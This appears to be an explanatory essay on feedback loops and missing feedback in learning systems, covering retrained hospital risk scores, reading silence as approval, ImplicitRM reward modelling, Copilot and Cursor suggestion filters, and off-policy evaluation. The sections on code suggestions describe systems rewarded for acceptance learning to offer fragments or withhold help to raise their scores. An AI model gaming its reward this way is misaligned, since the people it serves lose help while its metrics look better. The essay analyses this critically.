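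3. Analysts fit a new score, $\rho_1$, to the features from before the doctors acted and the outcomes from afterward. It estimates $E[Y \mid X, \mathrm{do}(\rho_0)]$, where $\mathrm{do}(\rho_0)$ means that someone calculated the first score and gave it to the doctors.
4. The hospital replaces $\rho_0$ with $\rho_1$. Doctors now act on $\rho_1$, whose estimates were correct only while they were acting on $\rho_0$.

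One of their examples is a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. The first score shows the danger, so doctors take patients off the drug. The second score combines January's prescriptions with admissions later in the year, so it underestimates the danger. Doctors who trust it may start prescribing the drug again.

Repeated retraining can make a model's risk scores alternate between high and low. Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk of emergency admission, and regular nurse visits would cut this to 10%. The hospital sends a nurse to anyone who scores above 30%, and it retrains the model each year on the previous year's admissions. The first score is 60%, so these patients get visits and 10% of them are admitted. The retrained score is 10%, so the visits stop and admissions return to 60%. As this cycle repeats, the patients get visits only every other year, even though each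 score is accurate for the data behind it.

Now suppose the hospital gives more help to patients with higher scores, and each percentage point of predicted risk brings enough help to lower the actual risk by half a point. The successive scores are 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, settling at 40%. Patients with a score of 40% get the help that goes with that score, and 40% of them are admitted. Liley and colleagues describe this as a score that predicts its own effect.

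They write the general rule as $\rho_{e+1} = h(\rho_e)$, where $e$ counts the rounds. $h$ slopes downward because a higher score brings more help, and $h(z_0) = z_0$ for exactly one score $z_0$. If the slope at that point is $-1$ or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they started at $z_0$. If the slope stays strictly between $-1$ and $0$ over the relevant range, they converge. The theorem assumes a smooth response, whereas the nurse example has a sharp cutoff, but the mechanism is the same. The theorem also assumes new patients in every round, training on the latest round only, and perfect estimation, so larger samples wouldn't prevent the alternation.

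A score can settle without making the best use of resources. Liley and colleagues construct a case with two kinds of patient in which the settled score leads to bad outcomes for 42.8% of patients. A different score with the same total cost of treatment leads to a slightly lower rate, 42.3%.

Retraining can also make a better model look worse. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, an initial crude score that gave every patient one of two risk levels had an average error of 0.124. A more suitable model had an average error of 0.056 when nobody intervened, but 0.197 when it was fitted to data collected after doctors had acted on the crude score. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 would keep the crude score.

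The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a larger simulation, run with the Icahn School of Medicine, of prediction models in hospitals. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* gives the figures. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% in specificity after a single retraining, which means it set off the alarm for many more patients who survived. In a second scenario, the researchers built a new mortality model after the hospital had started using a model for kidney injury, and the new model lost 8% to 15% in specificity. Interventions prompted by one model can therefore spoil the training data for another.

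Liley and colleagues consider simple retraining appropriate when nobody acts on the score, for example when a surgeon uses it only to tell patients their chances. Otherwise, they suggest recording patients' features again after doctors have acted, fixing in advance what doctors do at each score, or leaving some patients without a score.

### Predictions that come true because someone acted on them

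In these examples, acting on a prediction prevented the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls this a self-negating loop and contrasts it with a self-fulfilling one. In the paper's banking example, a lender predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost causes the default. Acting on a prediction can therefore also change the outcomes of accepted loans, even though the lender has those outcomes on file.

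*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model, trained on patients from 2015 to 2020, that predicts a 9% chance of survival for someone with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The patient dies without it, and the prediction looks correct. When analysts retrain the model, its data include more transplant patients who died without ECMO, so the predicted survival for such patients falls further.

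*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that routine accuracy checks may not catch a harmful model. In its main example, a cancer center wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, so it keeps treating only those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

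Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumor, and the center used to treat them all. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 60 survive for six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. The new policy withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumors, so 20 more of them die. The model's ranking score is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. This score rises from 60% to 71% under the new policy because the gap between the two groups' survival rates has widened. If a treatment helps patients of every kind, the score never falls when a hospital that used to treat everyone starts treating only those expected to do well.

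The reverse can also happen. If a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats high-risk patients, a fall in the model's ranking score means the treatment is helping. A hospital that mistook the fall for failure would withdraw a model that was saving lives.

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match actual rates. For example, about 40% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% should survive. Checking calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy case, where only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumors now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, it has not affected outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference. A hospital that insists on stable calibration will therefore keep only models that don't affect outcomes. These results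 cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. The researchers think the most reliable test is to give the model to randomly selected caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### Patients who might have woken up

After a cardiac arrest, many patients reach hospital alive but in a coma. If doctors and family expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody finds out whether the expectation was right. Machine learning researchers have commonly counted such patients as failures to recover, which mostly trains a model to predict when doctors will withdraw life support.

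*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients treated at one American medical center between 2010 and 2022. The neurological outcome was clear for 1,068 of them: 726 regained consciousness and left hospital, and 342 were brain-dead or in a very poor neurological state. The other 1,429, or 57%, died before their neurological outcome was clear. Of these, 867 died after life support was withdrawn. The remaining 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest, so their outcomes were not necessarily hidden by anyone's decision.

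In an earlier study, three to five experts read an anonymous case summary for each of the 1,429 uncertain patients and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital if life support had continued. They chose from seven ranges, from no chance to more likely than not. For 518 patients, every expert put the chance at 1% or less, and for 225, every expert put it higher. For the other 686, almost half, the experts disagreed about whether the chance was above 1%. Even a difference around 1% can influence whether treatment continues.

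Shen and colleagues then trained models that handled the uncertain patients differently. The *Brier score* below is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

| Model | Use of uncertain patients | Ranking score, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Left out | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
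| Decision trees | Left out, with known cases reweighted | 0.865 | 0.124 | 0.390 |
| Decision trees | Assumed not to recover | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
| Decision trees | Given the experts' average | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network | Left out | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | Pulled strongly toward the experts' average | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The models' ranking scores are almost identical, so they give a hospital little reason to prefer one model over another. But the two neural networks predict very different chances of recovery for patients whose outcomes are uncertain. Reweighting the known cases, the standard correction for selective labels, barely changes the result.

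Closer agreement with the experts made predictions worse for patients whose outcomes were known. Predicting the group's average recovery rate of 68% for every one of those patients would give a Brier score of about 0.22, much better than the last network's 0.407. That network also counted each known poor outcome 32 times in training, which explains some of its worse score. Shen and colleagues see this as a trade-off that a hospital must make openly, based on which mistakes it considers worse.

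Shen and colleagues stress that the experts' estimates are not a substitute for the missing outcomes. Another reason for caution is that, in the table, decision trees that assumed no uncertain patient would recover came closer to the experts' estimates than trees trained on the experts' own average. Most of the expert ratings were at or near zero, so a model's predictions can be close to them on average even if it predicts no recovery for the few patients in whom the experts saw a real chance. The experts' pessimism may also come partly from experience in hospitals that withdraw life support from similar patients.

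### When the assistant gets there first

When an assistant orders a curry at six without being asked, it prevents the request that the user would have made at seven, much as intensive care prevented deaths among asthmatic patients. If the log includes the assistant's order, readers can see that the user's request is missing, but if the log only counts requests per day, it records a zero, which is an altered outcome.

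A thermostat can fall into the same cycle as the hospital with the nurse. Suppose someone turns up the heating at half past six every morning, and the thermostat learns to warm the house at six, so the person stops touching the dial. If the thermostat retrains on last month's adjustments, which now include no morning requests for heat, it will stop warming the house at six until the person gets cold and starts turning the dial again.

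An assistant that acts early can also make its own predictions come true. For example, it predicts that the user will have curry on Tuesday and orders one, and the user eats it because it is there. The log then has another Tuesday with curry, even if the user would have chosen something else.

Early help can affect later evenings too. Suppose that after months of dinners arriving on most weekdays, the user assumes that food is on its way. Over 60 weekdays when the assistant waits, they now ask for dinner on 30, when they would once have asked on 48. Someone reading the log would infer that they want dinner ordered on half of weekdays instead of 80%, though their appetite is the same. The log correctly records that the assistant waited on those evenings, but its behavior on earlier evenings changed the outcome. The main analysis by Liley and colleagues avoids this complication by assuming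 new patients in each round, but an assistant usually serves the same person every day.

Acting early may also change what the user wants. Someone who gets a curry every Tuesday may develop a taste for it or grow sick of it. A doctor clearly needs to know the risk of pneumonia without treatment, and treatment doesn't change whether death is bad. It is less clear that the assistant should choose tonight's order by what the user would want if it had never ordered a curry, because a taste the assistant helped create is still the user's taste. Machine-learning researchers study the general case, in which a prediction changes the outcome being predicted, as *performative prediction*.

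A more basic difference from the medical case is that a hospital directly observes whether a patient died, which is what the pneumonia models predict, but an assistant never observes a preference. Someone has to infer it from behavior such as requests, cancellations and empty plates, even when the assistant has changed nothing. The people who read the pneumonia rules could also tell that something was wrong because they knew from medicine that asthma is dangerous. Someone who infers from a log that a user doesn't want dinner on Thursdays has no comparable body of knowledge to check that against.

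## What acceptance, objection and silence say about preference

When an assistant orders a curry unasked and the user says nothing, the user may have wanted it. They may also have noticed the order too late to cancel, found cancelling too much trouble, or given up because the dinners kept coming after earlier cancellations. In all four cases, the log shows an order with no objection.

The last three are common enough to matter. Most people don't give feedback even when it takes only one click. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1% to 3% for the share of users who give a language model's responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

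In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) used simulated customers to study cases where people don't notice a problem or are resigned to it. Small language models worked through tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate model that saw only the customer's request and reaction. In a customer-service test, customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Even explicit thanks is poor evidence that the agent succeeded if the person can't see the result.

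In a shopping test, some customers reacted to a failure by politely giving up. One version of the judge scored this as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after training on such cases on the first night. Kongsilp built another version that first checks whether the customer gave a clear verdict. It treats silence as unclear and leaves it out of training. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work, because clear verdicts were scarce.

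People who are resigned to a cold home can also appear thrifty. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, warns that low energy use can mean efficient heating, empty rooms, a choice to use less, or a home that is harmfully cold because the household can't afford to heat it. A thermostat that treats an untouched dial as a sign of comfort would count the last case as a success.

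### One cancellation for every four unwanted dinners

The dinner user always asks for dinner when they want it, but suppose they cancel only a quarter of the orders they don't want. The assistant now orders dinner every evening for 1,000 evenings. As before, the user wants it on 600 of them, so 400 orders are unwanted. The user cancels 100 of those and never cancels an order they wanted. The log therefore contains 1,000 orders and 100 cancellations. Someone who reads silence as approval will conclude that the user wanted 90% of the dinners, when the true figure is 60%.

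Ignoring the silent evenings, as Kongsilp's judge does, would be worse here. This user never sends praise, so the only feedback comes from the 100 cancellations, and the estimate drops to 0%. Leaving out silence works only if satisfied people give feedback about as often as dissatisfied ones.

Let $w$ be the share of dinners the user wants, and $c$ the chance that they object to an unwanted one. The log reveals only the overall rate of objections, which is

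$$c\,(1 - w) = 0.10, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = 1 - \frac{0.10}{c}.$$

| Chance of objecting to an unwanted dinner ($c$) | Share of dinners wanted ($w$) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 12.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% |

Every row produces the same 100 cancellations. If nothing else is known about $c$, any value of $w$ from 0% to 90% fits the log. A longer log would give a more precise estimate of the 10%, but it would not narrow this range. Statisticians say $w$ is not *identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. A rough guess at $c$ doesn't help much, because when objections are rare, a small change in $c$ causes a large change in $w$. Guessing 20% instead of 25% changes the estimate of $w$ from 60% to 50%.

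The upper limit of 90% holds only if the user never cancels a dinner they wanted. A user who wants dinner every evening, but cancels one in ten because they like to choose for themselves, also produces 100 cancellations, so $w$ could be as high as 100%.

Comparing cancellation rates between different kinds of evening doesn't avoid the problem. The 400 unwanted dinners fall on 120 of the 600 weekdays and 280 of the 400 weekend days. If the user cancels a quarter of each, the log shows cancellations on 5% of weekdays and 17.5% of weekend days, which correctly suggests that weekend orders are less welcome. But suppose the user is often out at weekends and misses the notification, so they cancel half of the unwanted weekday dinners and a seventh of the unwanted weekend ones. The log then shows 60 weekday cancellations and 40 weekend ones, a rate of 10% for both, though the user wants dinner on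 80% of weekdays and 30% of weekend days.

### Splitting silence into groups

Designers of language models face the same problem when they try to learn from ordinary use. A user who copies a response probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have liked it just as much. People often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy good replies in a chat. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case called ImplicitRM. It trains a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like a response. Developers then use the reward model to train the language model.

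For response $i$, let $Y_i^* = 1$ if the user likes it, and let $T_i = 1$ if the user is disposed to act on a response they like. The log shows a copy only if both are true:

$$Y_i = Y_i^*\,T_i .$$

A bail record has the same form, but the court knows whom the judge released, whereas nobody records whether a user was in the mood to copy things. (A dinner cancellation is also a product, of not wanting the dinner and being willing to object. So is a request from someone who sometimes forgets to ask.)

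ImplicitRM uses two networks. One estimates $p_i$, the chance that the user likes the response, and the other estimates $t_i$, the chance that they are disposed to act. Suppose the current estimates for some kind of response are $p = 0.6$ and $t = 0.5$. Then 100 such responses should divide into four groups:

| | Disposed to act | Not disposed to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes the response** | 30, all copied | 30, no signal |
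| **Dislikes the response** | 20, no signal | 20, no signal |

Of the 70 responses that nobody copied, users liked 30, or 43%. ImplicitRM therefore treats each uncopied response as 43% liked and 57% disliked, instead of counting it as a failure. If $q_i$ is this share, or 1 for a copied response, the preference network learns by minimizing

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,q_i \log p_i + (1-q_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big].$$

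The second network learns in the same way from the estimated share of users who were disposed to act. For uncopied responses, that share is 20 of the 70. The method then recalculates the four groups from the new estimates and repeats the process.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated responses. They compared it with 14 other methods and with a naive model that counted every response without feedback as disliked. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions explain.

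| Dataset | Naive model | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive model was largest when feedback was rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when one liked response in ten drew feedback, and about 0.10 when nine in ten did. The researchers also used the reward models to train language models to refuse harmful requests. On one safety benchmark, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.883 after training with ImplicitRM and 0.765 after training with the naive reward model.

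### What could separate the two factors

Other sizes for the four groups fit the data just as well. If users like 50% of the responses and are disposed to act on 60% of occasions, they again copy 30 in 100. The data determine only the product $p \times t$, because the chance of a copy is $pt$ and the chance of no copy is $1 - pt$. ImplicitRM's updates do not resolve this ambiguity. Starting from 60% liked and 50% disposed to act, ImplicitRM attributes 43% of the 70 uncopied responses to users who liked them, adds the 30 copies, and returns to 60% liked. Starting from 50% liked and 60% disposed to act, it returns to 50% liked.

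Wang and colleagues prove that their objective is unbiased: on average, it equals the one they would use if they could see everyone's preferences. But the proof assumes that the probabilities of the four groups are correct, and calculating them requires knowing the preferences. It also assumes that, for a given response, liking it and being disposed to act are independent. Even if they are, any two probabilities with the right product fit the data equally well. The two networks have the same design and input, so swapping their outputs would not change the fit. Restricting the kinds of function the networks can learn might single out one answer, but that answer would come from the restriction rather than the data.

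The source of the feedback explains these otherwise puzzling good results. The researchers generated it themselves from explicit ratings, some of them from GPT-4, which they divided at the median into liked and disliked. By their formula, every liked response drew an action and so did half of the disliked ones, though an action on a disliked response makes no difference to the log, since $Y_i = 0$ either way. They then hid liked responses at random until a chosen share still showed feedback. So as the paper describes it, every liked response had the same chance of showing feedback, and the responses most likely to show it were the ones most likely to be liked. Real users who copy facts but not conversation would break that link. The experiments show that ImplicitRM copes well when feedback on liked responses is missing at random, but not whether it can distinguish a dull response from a good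 one that nobody copies.

Separating the factors requires information from outside the log, and the most direct way to get it is to ask the user. Of the 1,000 evenings, 900 are silent, and the user did not want dinner on 300 of those. If the assistant asks about 90 silent evenings chosen at random, the user should report about 30 unwanted dinners. Scaling up to all 900 silent evenings gives 300, and adding the 100 cancellations gives 400, so $c$ is 25% and $w$ is 60%.

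This depends on the user knowing and reporting what they wanted. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) challenges the idea that explicit feedback is reliable. It recommends learning from which suggestions people accept, how long they deliberate and how often they override the system. That may be sound advice for choosing when to offer help with an email, but the system would still have to interpret silence. Chang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which frequent requests for feedback could reduce satisfaction.

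The assistant could also make objecting easier. Suppose the user can cancel with one tap on randomly chosen evenings and has to phone the restaurant on the others. If they cancel 30% of dinners on the one-tap evenings and 10% on the others, then at least 30% of the dinners are unwanted, and $w$ is at most 70% instead of 90%. The user is also three times as likely to object when it takes one tap. But they might cancel all the unwanted dinners on those evenings or only three-quarters of them, so the exact value of $w$ is still unknown.

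A third source is a mistake that nobody could want. If a fault makes the assistant order the same dinner twice on 20 evenings, and the user cancels the duplicate on five of them, that suggests $c$ is about 25%. This estimate applies to unwanted dinners only if people object to them as readily as to duplicates, and a duplicate is more obviously an error.

### An objection takes time

Someone who will object still has to notice the problem first, which takes time. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, measured this delay using data from 27,764 smart thermostats whose owners had agreed to share it. Each thermostat recorded its temperature setting and motion sensor signals every five minutes. The researchers looked for manual changes made while someone was home and within two hours of the previous change. They used the size of each manual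 change as a measure of the person's discomfort.

Half of the 2°F changes to the setting toward more heating or cooling came within about 30 minutes of the previous change. For 8°F changes, half came within roughly 15 to 18 minutes. The main analysis, which covered people living alone, found that about 28% of 2°F changes in the cooling season came within 10 minutes, 50% within 30 and 60% within 40.

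Suppose a thermostat makes 100 small changes to save energy, and 40 of them would lead to an override of this kind within two hours. If it checks for objections after 10 minutes, it will find about 11, compared with 20 after 30 minutes and 24 after 40 minutes. In the notation of the dinner example, the chance of seeing an objection within $m$ minutes is $c \times F(m)$, where $F(m)$ is the share of eventual objectors who have acted by then. An analyst who knew $c$ but ignored the delay would still overestimate approval.

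The thermostat makes this worse if it acts again. Suppose it lets a room warm by 2°F at 6:00, sees no override by 6:10, and lets the room warm by another degree. About 29 of the 40 people who would have objected to the first change have not yet done so. If they override the thermostat now, their objection will be logged against the second change, and the first will look like a success. If the thermostat reverses the first change instead, they may never object at all. Unlike a lender waiting for a loan to run its course, the agent cuts the wait short by acting again, so the time it leaves between actions partly determines how much approval it appears to have.

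A short gap also distorts which mistakes the thermostat learns about. Because very uncomfortable people act sooner, a 15-minute window captures close to half of the 8°F overrides but a smaller share of the 2°F ones. An agent that acts every 15 minutes would learn to avoid severe errors but keep repeating mild ones. Some objections take hours to appear. Kane and Sharma cite a Massachusetts pilot in which an electricity company adjusted customers' thermostats when demand was high. About 10% of participants overrode the change or opted out during a three-hour event, and up to 30% did during an eight-hour one.

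These delays describe only people who did override. The data cannot show how many others were uncomfortable but put on a sweater instead, so they help to estimate $F(m)$ but not $c$. They also don't reliably show who was at home. The researchers cite tests in which motion sensors of this type detected people only 33% of the time they were present. To compensate, they counted a home as occupied through gaps of up to half an hour without detected motion. A thermostat with the same sensors would often fail to distinguish a contented person from an empty room.

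An override is not always an objection to what the thermostat did. In more than half of the cases that Kane and Sharma studied in single-person households, people were changing a setting they had chosen themselves. Only about 28% of users left a manual setting alone for the next hour, so the first correction is often a poor guide to the temperature the person wants. Korus-Du and colleagues add that the same override can mean that the system predicted wrongly, that someone wants to be in control, that the household has reached a compromise, that a vulnerable person needs warmth, or that the schedule costs too much. These reasons call for different responses, since someone who turns down the heat to save money, for example, may still prefer a warmer house.

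### Learning from accepted code

When an assistant orders dinner without being asked, the user's silence looks like acceptance, because the dinner arrives unless the user objects. In code editors, silence counts as rejection. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, shows a suggestion in gray text when the programmer pauses. The programmer can press a key to accept it, but if they keep typing, the log records a rejection.

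In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found evidence that rejections in Copilot often reflect what the programmer was doing as well as the quality of the code. In an earlier study, 21 programmers had reviewed their sessions and labeled what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking or reading documentation. A model that predicted acceptance was right 62% of the time using the log alone and 84% of the time with the programmers' labels added.

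Mozannar and colleagues wanted Copilot to show a suggestion only if it would save time. Under their assumptions, that requires the chance of acceptance to exceed

$$\frac{\text{time to check the suggestion} + \text{time waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code after rejecting} - \text{time to edit after accepting}} .$$

If a suggestion appears instantly and takes 5 seconds to check, and the programmer would spend 60 seconds writing the code or 20 seconds editing the suggestion, the threshold for showing it is a 5/40, or 12.5%, chance of acceptance. The threshold should vary with each suggestion, but the researchers could barely predict even the time spent checking, so they settled for hiding suggestions with a low predicted chance of acceptance.

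Their filter works in two stages. The first uses the code and the programmer's recent behavior to predict whether a suggestion is worth generating. Unless this stage rules the suggestion out with enough confidence, Copilot generates it, and the second stage determines whether to show it. The team trained and tested the filter on two weeks of data from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions. At one setting, it would have hidden 25% of the suggestions in the test data, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. For half of the hidden suggestions, Copilot would not have needed to generate any code.

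At a more aggressive setting, the filter hid 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. This sounds almost harmless, but most suggestions fail anyway. Of every 1,000 suggestions in the test data, programmers accepted 225. The filter would hide 529, including 46 that they had accepted, so it would remove a fifth of the suggestions people used. The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 38%, since 179 of the remaining 471 were accepted. (The paper gives 45.6%, which its authors expected to be an overestimate. Their formula subtracts too few of the hidden acceptances.)

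Mozannar and colleagues also tested using predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. They trained a model to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion, then used it to rank candidate suggestions for 164 Python problems with known solutions. The candidates for each problem were the full solution and every shorter piece of it that started at the beginning. The full solution was correct, so a good ranking would put it at or near the top. When the model was given the problem description and at least one line of the solution, it scored a piece from the first fifth of the remaining code highest in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, the top-scoring piece was just the first *token*, which is about the size of a word.

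Longer suggestions are accepted less often because the programmer has to be happy with every line. If a programmer is 90% likely to be happy with each line, and the lines are independent, they will accept one line 90% of the time but a seven-line solution only 48% of the time. A system trained to maximize acceptance is therefore rewarded for offering less. The researchers note that part of the bias could come from their training data, which included only suggestions Copilot had shown, and those may have been short. A dinner assistant that learned from cancellations would have the same incentive. Ordering a small snack every evening might produce fewer cancellations than ordering a full meal, even if the user wanted the meal more often than not.

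The code editor Cursor went further in 2025 and trained its suggestion model directly on users' decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple scoring rule. The model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

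$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by showing suggestions only when $p$ is above 25%. The rule Cursor actually uses is more complicated and takes account of the length of the suggestion, which may reduce the bias toward fragments.

The training method, called *policy gradient*, varies the model's behavior at random and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. It needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor repeatedly sends a new version to users, collects their reactions and updates the model, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The editor handles more than 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

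Together those two figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250 of them. Over the same work, the new model would make 790 suggestions and users would accept 32% of them, or about 253. Rejections would fall from 750 to 537, which would benefit anyone who finds bad suggestions distracting.

But neither this result nor the test of the Copilot filter measures the help that a system withheld. An acceptance rate covers only suggestions that appeared. When Cursor's model shows nothing, it scores 0 whether the programmer is typing happily or has been stuck for ten minutes. If a suggestion had a 60% chance of acceptance, showing it would have scored an expected 0.35 points, but the system doesn't record that loss. The model's random variation can reveal some of these missed chances, but only if the model still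 shows suggestions in those situations often enough to provide data.

The Copilot test seems to avoid this, because programmers had already reacted to every suggestion that the filter would have hidden, which makes it possible to count the 46 lost acceptances. But the test covers only moments when the old Copilot showed something, and it counts every rejected suggestion as worthless, though the researchers acknowledge that a rejected suggestion can still be useful. It also works only before a filter is in use, because programmers can't react to suggestions that a live filter hides, and GitHub has since put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot. Mozannar and colleagues say that finding out whether the filter makes programmers more productive would require a study with users.

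### What recent assistants do with silence

The assistants of 2025 and 2026 that start conversations or offer help unprompted mostly learn from reactions to the help they gave. Coco, the desktop assistant, also reviews moments when it held off. When ten people used it for a week in a study by Shao and colleagues, its score for choosing when to step in rose from 0.199 to 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score penalizes both missed chances and unnecessary interruptions. But when Coco records reactions to its suggestions, it has no separate value for a suggestion the user did not notice.

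*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for smart glasses that might show the time of the next bus as the wearer approaches a stop. Each feedback record contains the situation, the help that the assistant delivered and what the user said about it. A language model infers preferences from these records, such as that the user doesn't want schedule reminders at a particular bus stop. In a study with 20 people, 85% were satisfied and willing to use the assistant. But the records don't cover help that the assistant withheld, and the method doesn't estimate how likely a user is to comment. A wearer who is annoyed by the reminders but reluctant to talk to their glasses in public will keep getting them.

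Simulations can supply feedback that a real assistant would not get. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants*, tested a method called EOPA on 32 simulated users over 14 days. Every two and a half minutes, the assistant chose whether to speak, and the simulated user told it whether speaking would have been right, even if it had stayed silent. Speaking was right at only about 1.1% of these moments. A real assistant that spoke only at those moments would get no such feedback on the other 98.9%.

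Real users don't always respond, so the researchers repeated the test with some of the feedback removed. EOPA's score for timing fell from 30.5 out of 100 with all the feedback to 25.6 with half of it and 13.4 with a quarter. The best competing method scored 10.7 with all the feedback. But the feedback they removed was missing completely at random. People who say nothing because they are busy or have given up are not a random sample, and their missing reactions would bias the method's estimates as well as make them less precise.

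Xuan and colleagues suggest that future assistants use cameras and other sensors to work out why a user ignored a suggestion, since the user may have been physically occupied, talking to someone, on the move or uninterested. In a similar approach, Chang and colleagues used webcams to record where people looked as they read responses from language models, and also recorded their mouse movements, to predict which of two responses each person preferred. Predictions from the text alone were right about 55% of the time, and adding the recordings raised this to 64%. Mouse movements helped more than gaze, especially for long responses that required scrolling.

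Data like these could show whether a person saw a suggestion, and so whether silence meant they had missed it. They would not distinguish approval from resignation in someone who saw it and did nothing. The experiment also provided little evidence about inattention, because participants were paid to read the responses, had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and had to rate every answer. The researchers checked how much of the text each person had looked at and whether their summaries were adequate, and dropped 24 of the 83 workers. A home assistant would also have to learn from people who would fail such checks.

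## Estimating the missing feedback from logged decisions

Suppose the dinner assistant has been ordering on most weekdays, and its developers want to know how often the user would ask for dinner if it always waited. They could turn off the ordering for a few months and count requests. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to answer the question from the existing log instead, by estimating how one decision rule would perform from data collected under another. ("Policy" is the machine-learning term for a decision rule.)

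The result is an average over many evenings. A log may show that the user would ask on 60% of evenings without showing whether they would have asked last Tuesday. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) draw a similar distinction between whether braking hard will avoid an accident and whether hard braking prevented one.

### Counting one request as ten

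This time the assistant decides at random whether to wait, with a 10% chance on weekdays and a 50% chance on weekend days. Over 1,000 evenings, it waits on 60 of the 600 weekdays and gets 48 requests. It waits on 200 of the 400 weekend days and gets 60. That makes 108 requests on 260 evenings, or about 42%, although the user wants dinner on 60% of evenings. The raw rate is too low because the user wants dinner less often at weekends, and weekend days make up 77% of the evenings when the assistant waited but only 40% of all evenings.

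To correct for this, let each weekday on which the assistant waited stand for ten weekdays, and each such weekend day for two:

$$\frac{48}{0.1} + \frac{60}{0.5} = 480 + 120 = 600 .$$

This gives 600 evenings in 1,000, the true 60%. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call the method the *inverse propensity score* and trace it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. As before, $D_i = 0$ when the assistant waits on evening $i$, $R_i = 1$ if the user would ask were it to wait, and $X_i$ is the kind of day. If $e(X_i)$ is the propensity to wait, the estimate over $N$ evenings is

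$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(1-D_i)\,R_i}{e(X_i)} .$$

To see why this works, take a single evening. With probability $e(X_i)$ the assistant waits, and the evening adds $R_i/e(X_i)$ to the sum. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore

$$e(X_i)\cdot\frac{R_i}{e(X_i)} + \big(1-e(X_i)\big)\cdot 0 = R_i ,$$

which is exactly what the developers would have recorded had the assistant waited. The same holds for every evening, so the estimate is *unbiased*: it would be right on average if the assistant could draw its lots again many times. Any single log can still miss. The example comes out exactly right because I chose typical numbers for it.

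The same approach works for any rule, not just constant waiting. Each logged evening gets the weight

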